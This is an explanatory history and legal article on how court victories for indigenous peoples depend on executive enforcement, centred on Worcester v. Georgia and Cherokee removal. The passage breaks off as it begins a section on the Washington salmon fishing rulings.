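# Court victories for indigenous peoples that depended on executive enforcement

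## How a court's ruling is carried out

Since the early nineteenth century, courts in several countries have ruled for indigenous peoples (peoples whose ancestors held a territory before colonists or a later state took control of it) against governments, companies and settlers. Some rulings restored land, fishing rights or a homeland, while others changed little for years, or ever. Much of the difference came from what happened after the ruling, because a court has no police or army of its own and relies on others to carry out its decisions.

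Indigenous peoples often go to court, partly because they are usually too few to settle a land dispute by voting in a different government. Many also have legal claims that other minorities lack. Indigenous nations in North America and New Zealand made treaties in which the incoming state promised them such things as land, fishing rights or self-government. Judges can uphold the rights a nation kept or gained this way, called treaty rights, even if those rights have become unpopular. Peoples without treaties argue from constitutions, customary law or human rights conventions.

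### Hamilton on the weakness of courts

Alexander Hamilton wrote the best-known account of what courts lack, *The Federalist 78*, in 1788, during the campaign to ratify the United States Constitution. He argued that under the proposed government the executive would hold the sword, while the legislature would hold the purse and make the rules that fix everyone's rights and duties. The judiciary would have "neither FORCE nor WILL, but merely judgment", and would need the executive's help even to make its judgments effective.

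Hamilton used "will" to mean the freedom to choose what the law should be, which belongs to legislators. Judges may only say what the law already is. A court can decide a case only after somebody brings it, and then depends on other people to carry out the ruling.

Hamilton defended permanent tenure for judges by arguing that the judiciary was too weak to pose much of a threat to anyone's liberty and needed secure jobs to resist the other two branches. He also expected judges to protect "the minor party in the community" from a hostile majority. But a weak judiciary may struggle to protect a small people that has just beaten the government in court, because the executive and the legislature both answer to the majority that the judges ruled against.

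### From the decision to the use of force

Names and details vary between countries, but the federal courts of the United States offer a fairly typical sequence.

| Step | Who acts | Does that person answer to the executive? |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling and order | A judge | No |
| Notice to the losing party | Usually the court clerk or the winner's lawyers | No |
| Compliance or refusal | The losing party | Yes, if it is a federal agency or official |
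| Finding of civil contempt | A judge, usually at the winner's request | No |
| Prosecution for criminal contempt | A government prosecutor, or a private lawyer whom the judge appoints | The prosecutor does |
| Collection of fines, seizure of property | US marshals, on a judge's order | Yes |
| Arrest and jail | US marshals, on a judge's order | Yes |
| Force against organised resistance | Troops | Yes |

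A ruling is the court's decision on who is right, with the reasons for it. If the judge wants somebody to do something or to stop doing it, the judge issues an injunction, which is an order to a named party. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Enforcement of Court Orders Against the Executive Branch* (2025), a party can be punished for ignoring an injunction but not for ignoring a declaration, which only states the law. The holder of a declaration has to go back to court and ask for an injunction. Courts sometimes deliberately issue only a declaration. *Remedies for a Constitutional Crisis* (Baude, Bray and Levy, 2026) cites a 1969 dispute with Congress in which the Supreme Court stated the law and issued no command. When a higher court decides an appeal, it sends down a mandate, the formal document that tells the lower court to carry out its decision. The lower court judge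 then has to deal directly with the losing party.

A judge can fairly punish the losing party for disobeying an order only if that party knew about it. Notifying a private defendant is simple, but a government has thousands of employees, and an order that reaches its lawyers may not reach the officer who is about to violate it.

Most losing parties comply, some despite serious consequences for themselves. President Truman privately denounced the 1952 ruling against his seizure of the steel mills but obeyed it, as Baude and his co-authors recount, and President Nixon obeyed the 1974 ruling that led to his resignation. When compliance is in doubt, a judge usually starts by repeating the order in more detail. The Brennan Center's *What Courts Can Do If the Trump Administration Defies Court Orders* (2025) describes an example from February 2025. Judge John McConnell had ordered the government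 to release frozen federal grants, and its lawyers argued that the order was ambiguous. McConnell found the order clear and listed what the government had to restore, but imposed no penalty.

A party that disobeys a court order can be held in contempt. Civil contempt pressures the party to comply, so a fine or jail term ends when the party obeys. Criminal contempt punishes past disobedience. The president can pardon criminal contempt but not civil contempt. Criminal contempt cases go first to a government prosecutor. If the government declines, the judge must appoint another lawyer, though some lawyers and judges doubt that the Constitution allows this.

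A case from September 2026 gives an idea of what a court can do when the government disobeys its orders. Stephanie Gallagher, a federal judge appointed by President Trump, found his administration in contempt for deporting a 19-year-old asylum-seeker, identified in court papers as E.L.A., to El Salvador. Lotz (2026), in *Trump-appointed judge again holds admin in contempt over deportation*, reported that the deportation broke three orders, the oldest from November 2024, and that officials blamed "communication errors". According to ABC News' *Judge finds Trump administration in contempt for twice deporting asylum-seeker* (2026), E.L.A. had voluntarily flown back in August after an earlier deportation, surrendered to immigration custody and spent weeks in detention before being deported again. Besides finding the administration in contempt, Gallagher issued another order, requiring the government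 to bring him back.

Next, the court can impose fines, often by the day. In 2019 a federal court fined the Department of Education $100,000 for collecting loans from defrauded students after the court had told it to stop. If a private debtor doesn't pay, marshals can seize and sell its property. Sovereign immunity, the principle that nobody can obtain a remedy from the government unless Congress has consented, makes enforcement against the federal government harder, and lawyers disagree about whether it rules out fines altogether. An article in Just Security, an online law journal, argues for trying fines anyway, because Congress and the president could shield an agency's budget from a fine but would have to take responsibility for spending public money on disobedience.

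Physical force is the last step in carrying out a ruling. A federal judge ordered the arrest of a Kentucky county clerk who refused to issue marriage licences after the Supreme Court's ruling on same-sex marriage. When Southern governors refused to integrate their schools in the 1950s, President Eisenhower sent troops, though he did not much like the Supreme Court's decision. In both cases, the people who disobeyed were state or local officials outside the national executive. Enforcement is much harder when the national executive has itself lost the case, because it then commands the enforcer, the person who carries out the ruling. The enforcer need not be armed, since a ruling about land may depend on a registry clerk to record the title.

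### The marshals, and whether courts can do without them

The US Marshals Service has enforced federal court orders since 1789. Just Security's *When the Executive Defies the Judiciary* quotes two statutory provisions that could conflict. One makes the service a bureau of the Justice Department under the "authority and direction" of the Attorney General, whom the president appoints. The other makes it the marshals' primary mission to "obey, execute, and enforce all orders" of the federal courts. The president also appoints the marshal for each judicial district, with the Senate's consent. According to the Congressional Research Service, presidents have historically complied with federal court orders and have not told the marshals to ignore a contempt order.

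David Noll, a law professor at Rutgers, thinks that people who call the courts powerless put too much weight on the marshals being part of the executive branch. In *Civil Contempt Against a Defiant Executive* (2025), he focuses on civil contempt because no president can pardon it, and he recommends starting with measures that don't require marshals. Rozenshtein, Noll and Patja (2025) go through these measures one by one in an interview, *David Noll on Civil Contempt Against a Defiant Executive*.

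A judge can start with the government's lawyers, by punishing a lawyer who misleads the court, removing the lawyer from the case, or referring the matter to the body that grants law licences. These penalties matter because most government lawyers want a career after they leave government. According to Noll, a routine order to testify under oath was enough to make an agency comply in several recent cases. A judge can also fine an official personally, double the fine every few days, and forbid anyone else to pay it. Finally, the judge can find that the official is violating "clearly established law". That would remove qualified immunity, the doctrine that ordinarily protects officials from suits for damages, and allow the injured person to sue for money. Noll admits that this last idea is speculative.

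If an official still refuses, the judge can order an arrest. Noll thinks the president has no serious legal argument for calling off the marshals, so a marshal who carried out the arrest would be obeying the law. If the marshals refused, the court could appoint its own deputies. Federal courts did this fairly routinely in the nineteenth century, when they had few marshals, and Congress never repealed the underlying powers. In a separate article, *If the Marshals Go Rogue*, Noll suggests probation officers, court security officers, local police and sheriffs as deputies. The *Just Security* article on defiance adds a procedural rule that lets a judge, after a final judgment, have someone else perform the act the loser refused to perform, at the loser's expense. That rule would suit the transfer of a land title but would be much less useful for keeping settlers off the land.

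Sceptics start from the same statutes. *No Appeal, No Compliance, No Remedy* (2025), a post on a constitutional law blog, points out that civil penalties still need the executive's cooperation, since a president could threaten to dismiss marshals and have the Attorney General withhold resources from their office. The post adds that, because a winning party cannot appeal, the Supreme Court has no obvious way to take up a case if the government loses before a district judge, ignores the order and declines to appeal. Supreme Court orders are the most damaging for a government to defy.

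Past practice also partly supports the sceptics. The main study of contempt against federal agencies is Nicholas Parrillo's *The Endgame of Administrative Law* (2018). According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, judges sometimes find agencies and officials in contempt but rarely fine or jail anyone, and appeals courts often halt the penalties they do impose. Yet Parrillo opens with a report that managers at the Environmental Protection Agency took the threat of contempt "quite seriously and personally" even though the threat was not real.

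Noll discusses a discouraging precedent for court-appointed deputies. In 1861, at the start of the Civil War, a Union general refused to bring a prisoner named Merryman before Chief Justice Roger Taney. Taney wrote that the marshal could lawfully have summoned a posse of citizens to fetch the man, but excused him because the army would have won the fight. Noll concedes that a modern attempt could end with two groups of armed officers facing each other, and that nobody can predict what a given marshal would do.

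These doubts apply most to arrests and the use of deputies, and less to the milder measures, which can penalize particular lawyers and officials for disobedience. But even those measures take time, and Noll himself predicts longer and messier conflicts, without promising that the courts would win them. In a land dispute, delay favors whoever is in possession, because they keep the use of the land while the lawyers argue. Another weakness is that civil contempt lapses if a higher court cancels the order behind it.

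### How often a government disobeys

*Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power* (Thanawala, 2026), an Associated Press article, reviewed hundreds of pages of court records from the first 15 months of the second Trump administration. US district judges had found violations of their orders in at least 31 lawsuits over policy changes and other government moves, about one in eight of the lawsuits in which courts had at least temporarily blocked the administration's actions. Legal scholars and former judges could recall at most a few violations over the whole term of any other recent president.

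The review does not show that the government routinely ignores courts. In roughly seven of every eight blocked cases, no judge had found a violation, and officials eventually backed down in about a third of the 31 cases where one had. Officials can reverse even a much-publicised refusal. In 2025, senior officials said repeatedly that Kilmar Abrego Garcia, whom the government had wrongly deported to El Salvador, would never return, but they brought him back that June to face criminal charges.

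In 15 of the 31 lawsuits, an appeals court or the Supreme Court allowed the underlying policy, limited what the district judge could do about the disobedience, or both. A party has to obey even a mistaken order until a court lifts it, so a later reversal does not turn the earlier disobedience into compliance. The administration's defenders still see the higher courts' rulings as vindication, and one told Thanawala that officials were "generally complying, appealing and winning". Justice Sonia Sotomayor complained in a dissent that her colleagues were rewarding the disobedience.

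The figure of 31 also excludes individual immigration petitions, where Thanawala reports more than 250 further instances. Just Security's *The "Presumption of Regularity" in Trump Administration Litigation* (2025), updated to June 2026, puts the number of such cases at 740 or more. In some, officials kept prisoners locked up after a judge had ordered their release. A single detainee usually lacks the press coverage and well-funded lawyers that a policy dispute between a state and a federal department attracts.

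### Three ways to lose after winning

A court victory can be reversed on appeal. Even one that survives every appeal can have no practical effect, usually because of defiance, narrow compliance or legislative override.

Defiance occurs when the losing party refuses to do what the order requires, or when the enforcer refuses to make it comply. It can be openly declared or consist of inaction, as when President Andrew Jackson did nothing to enforce an 1832 ruling against Georgia's authority over the Cherokee.

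Narrow compliance means obeying the exact words of an order while withholding what would make it useful to the winner. The legal scholars Daniel Deacon and Leah Litman have called a similar practice "legalistic noncompliance". Thanawala describes a dispute over narrow compliance. In December 2025 a judge permanently blocked the Education Department from discontinuing grants that paid for school psychologists and social workers. The department then introduced new rules, including an initial six-month limit on funding, and its lawyers argued that the order did not forbid such a limit. Sixteen states said this was a way around the injunction. By May 2026 the judge had not ruled on the complaint, and some school districts had already sent out layoff notices.

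Judges can try to word their orders to prevent evasion, but Baude and colleagues show why no wording is sure to work. A detailed order constrains the losing party but leaves gaps between its details, while a broad one is harder to evade but easier to call ambiguous. Some judges may even write a narrow order deliberately, so that a hostile executive can comply with its literal terms and both sides avoid a confrontation.

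In a legislative override, the legislature passes a statute that cancels or narrows what the court recognised. Officials who then withhold the land or the right are following the law. Hamilton's answer was a written constitution that takes precedence over ordinary statutes and that judges apply against the legislature. This helps only where such a constitution exists and includes the right in question. Otherwise the winners have to persuade a parliament in which they hold few seats.

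## Worcester v. Georgia and the removal of the Cherokee, 1828–1838

In March 1832 the United States Supreme Court ruled in *Worcester v. Georgia* that Georgia had no authority over the land of the Cherokee, an indigenous nation of the American Southeast whose territory lay partly inside the state's borders. Six years later, soldiers forced nearly all of the Cherokee to leave. The Court had ordered a Georgia state court to free two white missionaries, which was much less than the Cherokee needed. It gave President Andrew Jackson no order, although people often describe the case as one of a president defying the Court.

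### Conflicting promises

The Cherokee fought on the British side in the Revolutionary War and made peace with the United States in the Treaty of Hopewell (1785). The treaty set a boundary, placed the Cherokee under American protection and allowed them to punish settlers who crossed the line and would not leave. According to *The Cherokee Cases* (Berutti, 1992), North Carolina refused to recognise the treaty, and by the time President Washington could act, too many settlers were on Cherokee land for him to enforce it. The Treaty of Holston (1791) moved the boundary west to take in the illegal settlements. In exchange, the United States guaranteed the Cherokee all their remaining land.

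In 1802 the federal government made Georgia a promise that was hard to reconcile with that guarantee. Georgia gave up its claim to what is now Alabama and Mississippi, and the United States agreed to end Indian title to land inside Georgia "as soon as it could be done peaceably and on reasonable terms". The Cherokee were not a party to this agreement, but as Norgren and Shattuck (1978) point out in *Limits of Legal Action*, they stood in its way simply by keeping to the treaty they had signed. The government could technically honour both promises while the Cherokee refused to sell, since a peaceful purchase needs a willing seller, but Georgia's politicians disagreed.

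Crepelle (2025) writes in *Indian Removal and the Cherokee Cases* that the officials who made the 1802 agreement had expected the Cherokee to dwindle or to sell under pressure. Instead, the nation grew more settled. Most of its people in Georgia farmed, many could read the script that Sequoyah, a Cherokee, had devised for their language, and some owned slaves, as their white neighbours did. In 1827 the Cherokee adopted a written constitution with a legislature, an executive and courts. Their chiefs had already told the federal government that they would never cede "one foot more of our land".

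Georgia's legislature responded in December 1828 with a law that claimed the Cherokee land for the state and declared the Cherokee constitution and laws void. Indians could no longer testify in Georgia courts in cases involving white people, so settlers could rob Cherokee families with little risk of punishment. After gold was discovered on Cherokee land in 1829, the state also forbade the Cherokee to dig for it.

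Jackson, who won the presidency in 1828 with strong support in Georgia, took the state's side. He withdrew the federal troops who had been protecting the Cherokee and said that a state could extend its laws over Indians within its borders. His administration also stopped paying the Cherokee government the yearly sums due for earlier land sales, and offered to divide the money among individuals instead. In May 1830 Congress passed the Indian Removal Act, by 102 votes to 97 in the House. The act let the president offer eastern nations land west of the Mississippi in exchange for their own. Jackson said that removal should be voluntary, but those who stayed would have to live under state law.

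### Corn Tassel and the first lawsuit

After failing to win support from the president or Congress, the Cherokee turned to the courts. They hired William Wirt, a former attorney general and an opponent of Jackson. While Wirt was deciding how to bring a case, a Georgia court convicted a Cherokee man, Corn Tassel, of murdering another Cherokee on Cherokee land. Wirt appealed, and the Supreme Court issued a writ of error, which orders a lower court to send up the record of a case so that a higher court can check it for mistakes.

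The writ reached Governor George Gilmer on 22 December 1830. He passed it to the legislature and promised to resist any attempt to enforce it. The legislators voted 35 to 7 to go ahead with the execution, and Georgia hanged Corn Tassel on Christmas Eve. His death left the Supreme Court with nothing to decide. Georgia ignored another of the Court's orders in the later murder case of James Graves.

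Wirt now had to find a way around the Georgia courts. *For Their Own Good*, a New Republic essay by Stephen Breyer, then a Supreme Court justice, describes Wirt's options. He could sue the president or a cabinet member, but then the justices would have to consider ordering the executive to use force against a state. He could sue individual trespassers, but that suit would probably begin before a hostile Georgia judge. Wirt chose to sue Georgia directly in the Supreme Court, which the Constitution allows a foreign state to do, so he had to argue that the Cherokee Nation was one.

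Everyone involved already saw the enforcement problem. Wirt told the justices that their job was to say what the law was, and that they should not assume the president would neglect his duty. Privately, he thought it only "possible (though not very probable)" that Jackson would have to give way to a ruling for the Cherokee.

In March 1831 the Court dismissed the suit, *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia*. The Bill of Rights Institute's *A Deep Stain on the American Character* gives the vote as 4–2. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that Indian nations were "domestic dependent nations", whose relation to the United States resembled that of a ward to a guardian. Since they were not foreign states, the Court had no jurisdiction to hear the case. Marshall also doubted that judges could properly restrain Georgia's use of "physical force", though he did not need to settle the point.

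Norgren and Shattuck read this as political caution by a chief justice who expected no help from Jackson. Some members of Congress were then trying to take away the Court's power to review state court decisions, and a ruling against Georgia might have given them the votes. Still, Marshall did not endorse Georgia's laws. He said the Court might be able to decide who had the right to the land in "a proper case with proper parties".

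### The missionaries

Georgia created such a case by arresting missionaries. A law of December 1830 required every white person living in Cherokee territory to get a state licence and swear to support Georgia's laws, or face at least four years' hard labour. Samuel Worcester, a minister from Vermont, was translating the Bible into Cherokee at New Echota, the Cherokee capital. He was also a friend and adviser of the Cherokee leaders, and the New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Worcester v. Georgia* describes the law as a response to his influence.

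Worcester refused to apply for a licence, and Georgia's guard arrested him in March 1831. A Georgia judge released him, ruling that he was a federal agent because he was postmaster of New Echota. When Gilmer asked the Jackson administration whether the missionaries worked for the federal government, it said they did not and dismissed Worcester as postmaster. The guard arrested him again in July. In September a jury convicted him and ten other men, and the judge sentenced each of them to four years' hard labour. Gilmer offered them pardons if they would obey the law, and nine accepted. Worcester and a missionary doctor, Elizur Butler, went to the penitentiary so that the Supreme Court would have a case to hear.

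Their appeals avoided the problem that had defeated the first lawsuit, because the person appealing did not have to be a foreign state. Under a federal statute of 1789, the Supreme Court could review a state court's judgment if that court had upheld a state law against a claim that the law violated a federal treaty. Worcester had made such a claim at his trial, based on the Cherokee treaties.

### What Marshall held

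Georgia sent no lawyer to the hearing. On 3 March 1832 the Court ruled against the state in much broader terms than freeing two prisoners required.

Marshall, in *Opinion of the Supreme Court of the United States*, began by addressing the claim that Europeans had acquired America by discovering it. In his account, the European powers had agreed that whoever discovered a territory would have the sole right to buy land there. This agreement excluded rival Europeans, but it could not take anything from the people who already lived there, because they had never consented to it. Royal charters that seemed to grant land from coast to coast therefore conveyed only a right to buy whatever the inhabitants were willing to sell.

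Marshall then turned to the treaties. Some phrases in the Treaty of Hopewell seemed to weaken the Cherokee claim to self-government, including one that gave Congress the right of "managing all their affairs". Marshall reasoned that the Cherokee negotiators, who could not write and probably could not read English, would have taken this to be about trade, the subject of that article. They could hardly have meant to give up governing themselves in a clause about trade. He also held that they had not given it up by accepting American protection. "Protection does not imply the destruction of the protected," he wrote, reasoning that a weak nation could ally itself with a strong one and remain a nation.

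Finally, the Constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land and gives relations with Indian nations to the federal government. Marshall concluded that the Cherokee had their own territory, "in which the laws of Georgia can have no force". The licence law and the convictions were void. Justice Henry Baldwin dissented on procedural grounds. Justice John McLean agreed that Georgia was in the wrong, but thought that Indian nations inside the states should eventually move west or merge with their neighbours.

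The judgment in Worcester's case bound the parties, Worcester and the State of Georgia. The Cherokee Nation had hired the lawyers but was not a party, and neither was the federal government. Marshall's reasoning covered all the laws Georgia had imposed on the Cherokee since 1828, and other courts were supposed to follow it in later cases. But the Court did not order any settler to leave Cherokee land, nor did it order Georgia to return the gold mines or let the Cherokee legislature meet.

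### How Georgia avoided the order

Some writers, including the historian Charles Warren, have claimed that the Court never issued a mandate to the Georgia court (Longaker 1956, *Andrew Jackson and the Judiciary*). Berutti claims more narrowly that the Court skipped its usual step of preparing a mandate for federal marshals because it expected Jackson to ignore one.

The Court's papers show that Warren was mistaken. The judgment in Butler's case survives in the National Archives, and DocsTeach's *Supreme Court Mandate to Carry the Judgment into Execution* reproduces it. The judgment, dated 3 March 1832, annuls Butler's conviction, ends the proceedings against him and orders "a special mandate" to go to the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, which had tried him. Berutti is right that it contains no instruction to marshals; the Supreme Court was relying on the Georgia court to undo the conviction.

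On 17 March the missionaries' lawyers asked the Georgia court to accept the mandate and release the prisoners. The judge refused and would not enter anything in the court's records, including his refusal. The lawyers were allowed to swear an affidavit describing what had happened, but this did not replace an official record. They then went to the new governor, Wilson Lumpkin, who would not free the men or put his answer in writing.

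Norgren and Shattuck explain that the Supreme Court could take no further step without the missing paperwork, a formal record that Georgia had disobeyed. The justices also adjourned on the same day that the lawyers appeared before the Georgia judge, and they would not sit again until January 1833. Even with a signed and sealed refusal, the Court could not have acted for ten months, which the missionaries spent in prison.

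A modern judge might respond to such a refusal by starting contempt proceedings and, if necessary, sending marshals. In 1832 the case never got that far, because Georgia's officials disobeyed the Court's order without creating the document the Court needed to issue a stronger order.

### "Now let him enforce it"

Jackson supposedly said of the ruling, "John Marshall has made his decision; now let him enforce it." Longaker traces the words to a history of the Civil War that the newspaper editor Horace Greeley published in 1864, 32 years after the ruling. Greeley said he had heard the story from George Briggs, a Massachusetts congressman in 1832, who had died by the time the book came out.

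A letter Jackson wrote to his friend John Coffee in April 1832 is better evidence of what he thought. He wrote that "the decision of the supreme court has fell still born" and that the Court could not "coerce Georgia to yield to its mandate". He added that not one regiment of militia would march to save "them", apparently the Cherokee, even if he ordered it the next day, and that the government was too weak to protect them in a clash with the Georgians.

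The supposed quotation is a taunt, while the letter is mostly a prediction. Longaker thinks the two are compatible and suggests that Jackson meant something like "he can try to enforce it. I cannot." The legal scholar Steve Vladeck is more sceptical. In *Bonus 129*, an issue of his newsletter about the Supreme Court, he calls the quotation almost certainly apocryphal, partly because nobody recorded it at the time and partly because it would have made little sense. The case was about a Georgia criminal law, and the president had nothing to enforce yet.

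That second argument is weaker than it looks, since politicians often say things that a careful lawyer would not. A New York newspaper reported in 1832 that Jackson had claimed as much right to give the Court orders as it had to make him carry out its decisions. He probably did not say the famous words, but people at the time had good reason to think that he would not help.

The letter is not entirely reliable either. Jackson said that the government lacked the strength to coerce Georgia, but before the end of the year he threatened to coerce South Carolina. He had also spent three years telling Georgia that he agreed with it.

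### Whether Jackson had a duty to act

The Constitution tells the president to "take care that the laws be faithfully executed". Crepelle concludes that Jackson flouted this duty. Others argue that he did not yet have a duty to act. Vladeck says the case cannot count as presidential defiance of the Court because neither Jackson nor the federal government was a party. Berutti reaches a similar conclusion because the Court gave the marshals no order. He thinks the Court deliberately withheld one so that Jackson's inaction would not set a precedent that presidents may veto rulings. This is possible, but Berutti offers little evidence of the justices' intentions.

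Jackson's defenders seem to be right that the Court had not yet given him an order to carry out. It had sent the case back to a Georgia court. The next legal step was for the missionaries to return and complain that Georgia had disobeyed, and the president had nothing to enforce until the justices responded.

Jackson also had duties independent of the case. In the Treaty of Holston, the United States had guaranteed the Cherokee their land. The Trade and Intercourse Act of 1802 prohibited settlement on Indian land and provided for the removal of intruders, and Marshall's opinion described it as still in force. Jackson had stopped enforcing the act well before the missionaries went to prison.

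When the Senate asked President Jackson in 1831 why he was not enforcing the Trade and Intercourse Act of 1802 in Georgia, he replied that the act allowed him to use troops but did not require it, and that it no longer applied once Georgia had extended its laws over the area. He also argued that Congress could regulate trade only with Indians who lived outside the states, and that the federal government could enforce its laws against individuals but not against a state. Longaker calls these arguments "largely feeble rationalization". The claim that the act lapsed when Georgia extended its laws is especially hard to defend, because it would allow a state to cancel a federal statute by passing a conflicting law. The Supreme Court's opinion in Worcester, issued in March 1832, also went against Jackson's arguments.

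Jackson had political reasons as well. He wanted the Cherokee to move west, he disliked Marshall personally, and he wanted Georgia's votes in his 1832 re-election campaign. He also had to consider South Carolina, where politicians were claiming that a state could nullify, or cancel, a federal law it considered unconstitutional. In February 1831 a supporter of Jackson warned that these nullifiers hoped Jackson would fight Georgia over the Cherokee, because Georgia would then join them. The supporter predicted civil war if that happened.

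### Nullification and the pardon

On 24 November 1832, a South Carolina state convention declared the federal tariff void within the state and forbade appeals to the Supreme Court on the matter. Jackson replied on 10 December that no state could annul a federal law and that claiming such a power was "incompatible with the existence of the Union". He also backed the Force Bill, which Congress eventually passed, giving federal officials more power to enforce federal law against a resisting state.

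This put Jackson in an awkward position over Georgia, which had been disregarding a federal treaty much as South Carolina now proposed to disregard the tariff. Worcester's lawyers had announced in November that they would go back to the Supreme Court in January. If the justices again ordered the missionaries' release, Jackson would have to choose between using force against Georgia, which might push it into an alliance with South Carolina, and letting Georgia do what he had just called intolerable. He began to say that he would carry out whatever the Court decided.

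Georgia had its own reasons to settle. Governor Lumpkin did not want to join South Carolina in nullification, and he was being widely criticised for keeping two ministers in prison. Accounts differ on who acted first. According to *Cherokee Indian Cases*, a reference article, Jackson persuaded Lumpkin that freeing Worcester would separate Georgia from the nullifiers. Norgren and Shattuck emphasise the pressure on the missionaries. The governor's representatives told them that only their lawsuit kept Georgia from openly supporting Jackson, and that refusing a pardon could cause a civil war.

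The missionaries asked their employer, the American Board of Commissioners for Foreign Missions, for advice. The Board told them to withdraw, reasoning that the Court had already upheld their rights and those of the Cherokee and that another ruling would add little. Norgren and Shattuck suspect that a generous offer of federal aid, which arrived at about the same time, influenced the Board's decision. On 8 January 1833 Worcester told Wirt to stop all proceedings. He and Butler then wrote to Lumpkin that they still believed in their principles but feared for the country if they continued. Lumpkin took offence, so they sent a second letter apologising and left the matter to the "magnanimity of the State". Lumpkin freed them on 14 January.

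The governor granted the two men, as a favour, the release that the Supreme Court had ordered ten months earlier. Georgia did not have to accept the mandate or admit that the Court had any authority over it. At Lumpkin's urging the legislature had repealed the licence law, but it kept the laws that had taken the Cherokee's land and abolished their government.

Once Worcester and Butler withdrew, nobody was left to ask the Court to enforce its decision. The Cherokee could not revive a case they had never been a party to, and the Court had already ruled that they could not sue Georgia as a foreign state. A Cherokee whom Georgia convicted of a crime could still have appealed, as Corn Tassel had, but Georgia hanged Corn Tassel before the Court could hear his appeal.

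The Cherokee also lost political support. Many of their allies in Washington, including Wirt, had taken up their cause largely to embarrass Jackson. Wirt had once favoured removal, and he ran for president in 1832 against Jackson, who won easily. When Jackson then defended the Union against South Carolina, several of his leading critics began to support him, and even Marshall began to think better of him. Few of them wanted to reopen a quarrel with Georgia.

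### New Echota and the removal

Georgia kept distributing Cherokee land to white citizens by lottery, and life for the Cherokee became steadily harder. Some leaders, led by Major Ridge and his son John, who had both opposed removal, concluded that the Cherokee should get the best terms they could and leave. John Ross, the elected principal chief, still refused to go, and most of the nation supported him.

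Federal officials chose to negotiate with the Ridges. On 29 December 1835, at New Echota, they signed a treaty that gave up all Cherokee land in the East for $5 million and required the Cherokee to leave by May 1838. According to The New Republic, between 300 and 500 people took part, out of a population of more than 17,000. Ross sent Congress a protest calling the treaty a fraud. Crepelle reports that the protest carried 15,665 signatures, from a nation he puts at about 16,000 people. Almost everyone, including children, would have had to sign, so either the population figure is too low or some people signed for others. But opposition was clearly overwhelming. The Senate approved the treaty in 1836 by a single vote.

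General John Wool, who commanded the federal troops in the area, told Jackson much the same. He reported that almost all Cherokee opposed the treaty, and that many were living on roots and tree sap because they feared that taking government food would count as accepting it. Jackson ordered him to enforce the treaty, said that he no longer recognised any Cherokee government and forbade the Cherokee to meet to discuss the treaty.

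The deadline passed on 23 May 1838 with most of the Cherokee still at home. General Winfield Scott arrived three days later with 7,000 soldiers, who forced families into stockades and camps. The Cherokee then travelled to what is now Oklahoma on a journey known as the Trail of Tears. Crepelle estimates that about a quarter of the nation died on the way, while Norgren and Shattuck say a third. In a population of 16,000, those fractions would mean about 4,000 and more than 5,000 deaths respectively. Neither work gives a count to support its fraction.

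### Whether enforcement would have saved them

Jackson's enforcement of the order in *Worcester* would not alone have let the Cherokee keep their land. If Georgia had obeyed the order to the letter, Worcester and Butler would have gone home in March 1832, but the settlers would have stayed where they were.

If Georgia had instead accepted all of Marshall's reasoning and withdrawn its laws from Cherokee territory, the Cherokee could have reopened their legislature and courts, worked their own gold mines and tried to expel intruders. The federal government would also have lost its best means of persuasion, the threat that Indian nations must either leave or live under state law. That threat worked elsewhere. Crepelle describes how the neighbouring Choctaw decided that removal was their only option after Mississippi and Alabama copied Georgia's laws. The Ridges might never have changed their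 minds if Georgia had left the Cherokee alone.

Removal was federal policy, and the ruling did nothing to stop it. Marshall had held that dealings with the Cherokee were entirely a federal matter. This protected them from Georgia but left them dependent on a president and a Congress that wanted them to go. Even if the ruling had been enforced, the United States could still have looked for a few Cherokee willing to sign a removal treaty, and the Senate could still have ratified it. Marshall had relied on the rule that treaties are the supreme law of the land, and the government could cite the same rule to defend the Treaty of New Echota.

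Events in Florida suggest that the federal government would have kept trying to remove the Cherokee even if Georgia had withdrawn its laws. The Seminole said that a removal treaty attributed to them was invalid. The United States fought them from 1835 to 1842, spending roughly $30 million, about a year's federal budget, and removed most of them.

Enforcement might therefore have given the Cherokee more time and a stronger bargaining position. That time could have mattered, because the Removal Act had passed the House by only five votes and the Treaty of New Echota passed the Senate by one. But to stay permanently, the Cherokee also needed a federal government willing to keep its treaties, and no order in Worcester's case could have given them that.

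### Whether they should have gone to court

Norgren and Shattuck go further and argue that litigation left the Cherokee "worse off than before". In their account, the Supreme Court's 1831 decision approved a lower status for Indian nations, which could not sue as foreign states and whose members were not full citizens. They add that the 1832 victory depended on two missionaries and a group of politicians, all of whom eventually put other concerns first.

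Norgren and Shattuck think that determined armed resistance could have kept Georgia's settlers out, since the state began by encouraging individuals to move in rather than by sending an army. The Cherokee had shown their military skill in 1814, when they fought on Jackson's side against the Creek, another southern nation. On this view, the Cherokee passed up what may have been their only real chance because they believed too firmly in American law.

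The first part of the argument is persuasive, at least for the short term. Even courts outside Georgia ignored the 1832 ruling. In *State v. Foreman* (1835), Tennessee's judges allowed the state to apply its criminal law on Indian land. But to show that the lawsuits made things worse, one has to compare them with the alternatives, which were poor. Before Wirt filed anything, Georgia had passed its first laws against the Cherokee and Congress had passed the Removal Act. Armed resistance would have faced Georgia's militia and quite possibly federal troops, and Jackson could have presented it as an Indian war. The Seminole did fight, and most of them were also removed to the West.

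Lumpkin also blamed the lawsuits, though he had done as much as anyone to make them fail. When he was later a federal commissioner carrying out the Treaty of New Echota, some of the Cherokee's lawyers asked him to approve their bills, and he wrote that their work had been "one unmitigated curse to the Cherokee people".

The usual reply to Norgren and Shattuck is that the ruling later protected other Indian nations. Berutti argues that the Cherokee cases created important rights against the states, even though Jackson's policies kept the Cherokee of the 1830s from enjoying them. In the second half of the twentieth century the Supreme Court returned to Marshall's view that Indian nations have their own sovereignty, and the New Georgia Encyclopedia calls *Worcester* their "most powerful weapon" against state and local governments. Lawyers still argue about how much of the ruling survives. An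 article by Dylan Hedden-Nicely, publicised by the indigenous law blog Turtle Talk, defends its "continued vitality" against claims that it is dead.

This revival was already under way when Norgren and Shattuck wrote in 1978, and they called it "no small irony". It does not really answer their claim, which is about the people who brought the cases. Those people won a precedent that was of little use to anyone for more than a century. Still, the Cherokee could hardly have known in 1830 that a victory in the Supreme Court would do so little for them. Wirt recalled that "many distinguished men" had told them the Court would protect them.

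## Treaty salmon fishing in Washington State, 1974–2026

In February 1974 George Boldt, a federal judge in Tacoma, ruled that Indian tribes in western Washington could take up to half of the salmon that passed their traditional fishing places. State officials and state courts resisted the ruling for five years, much as Georgia had resisted the Supreme Court in 1832. But in Washington the United States had brought the lawsuit on the tribes' side, and the judge could call on federal agencies with patrol boats.

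### What "in common with" meant

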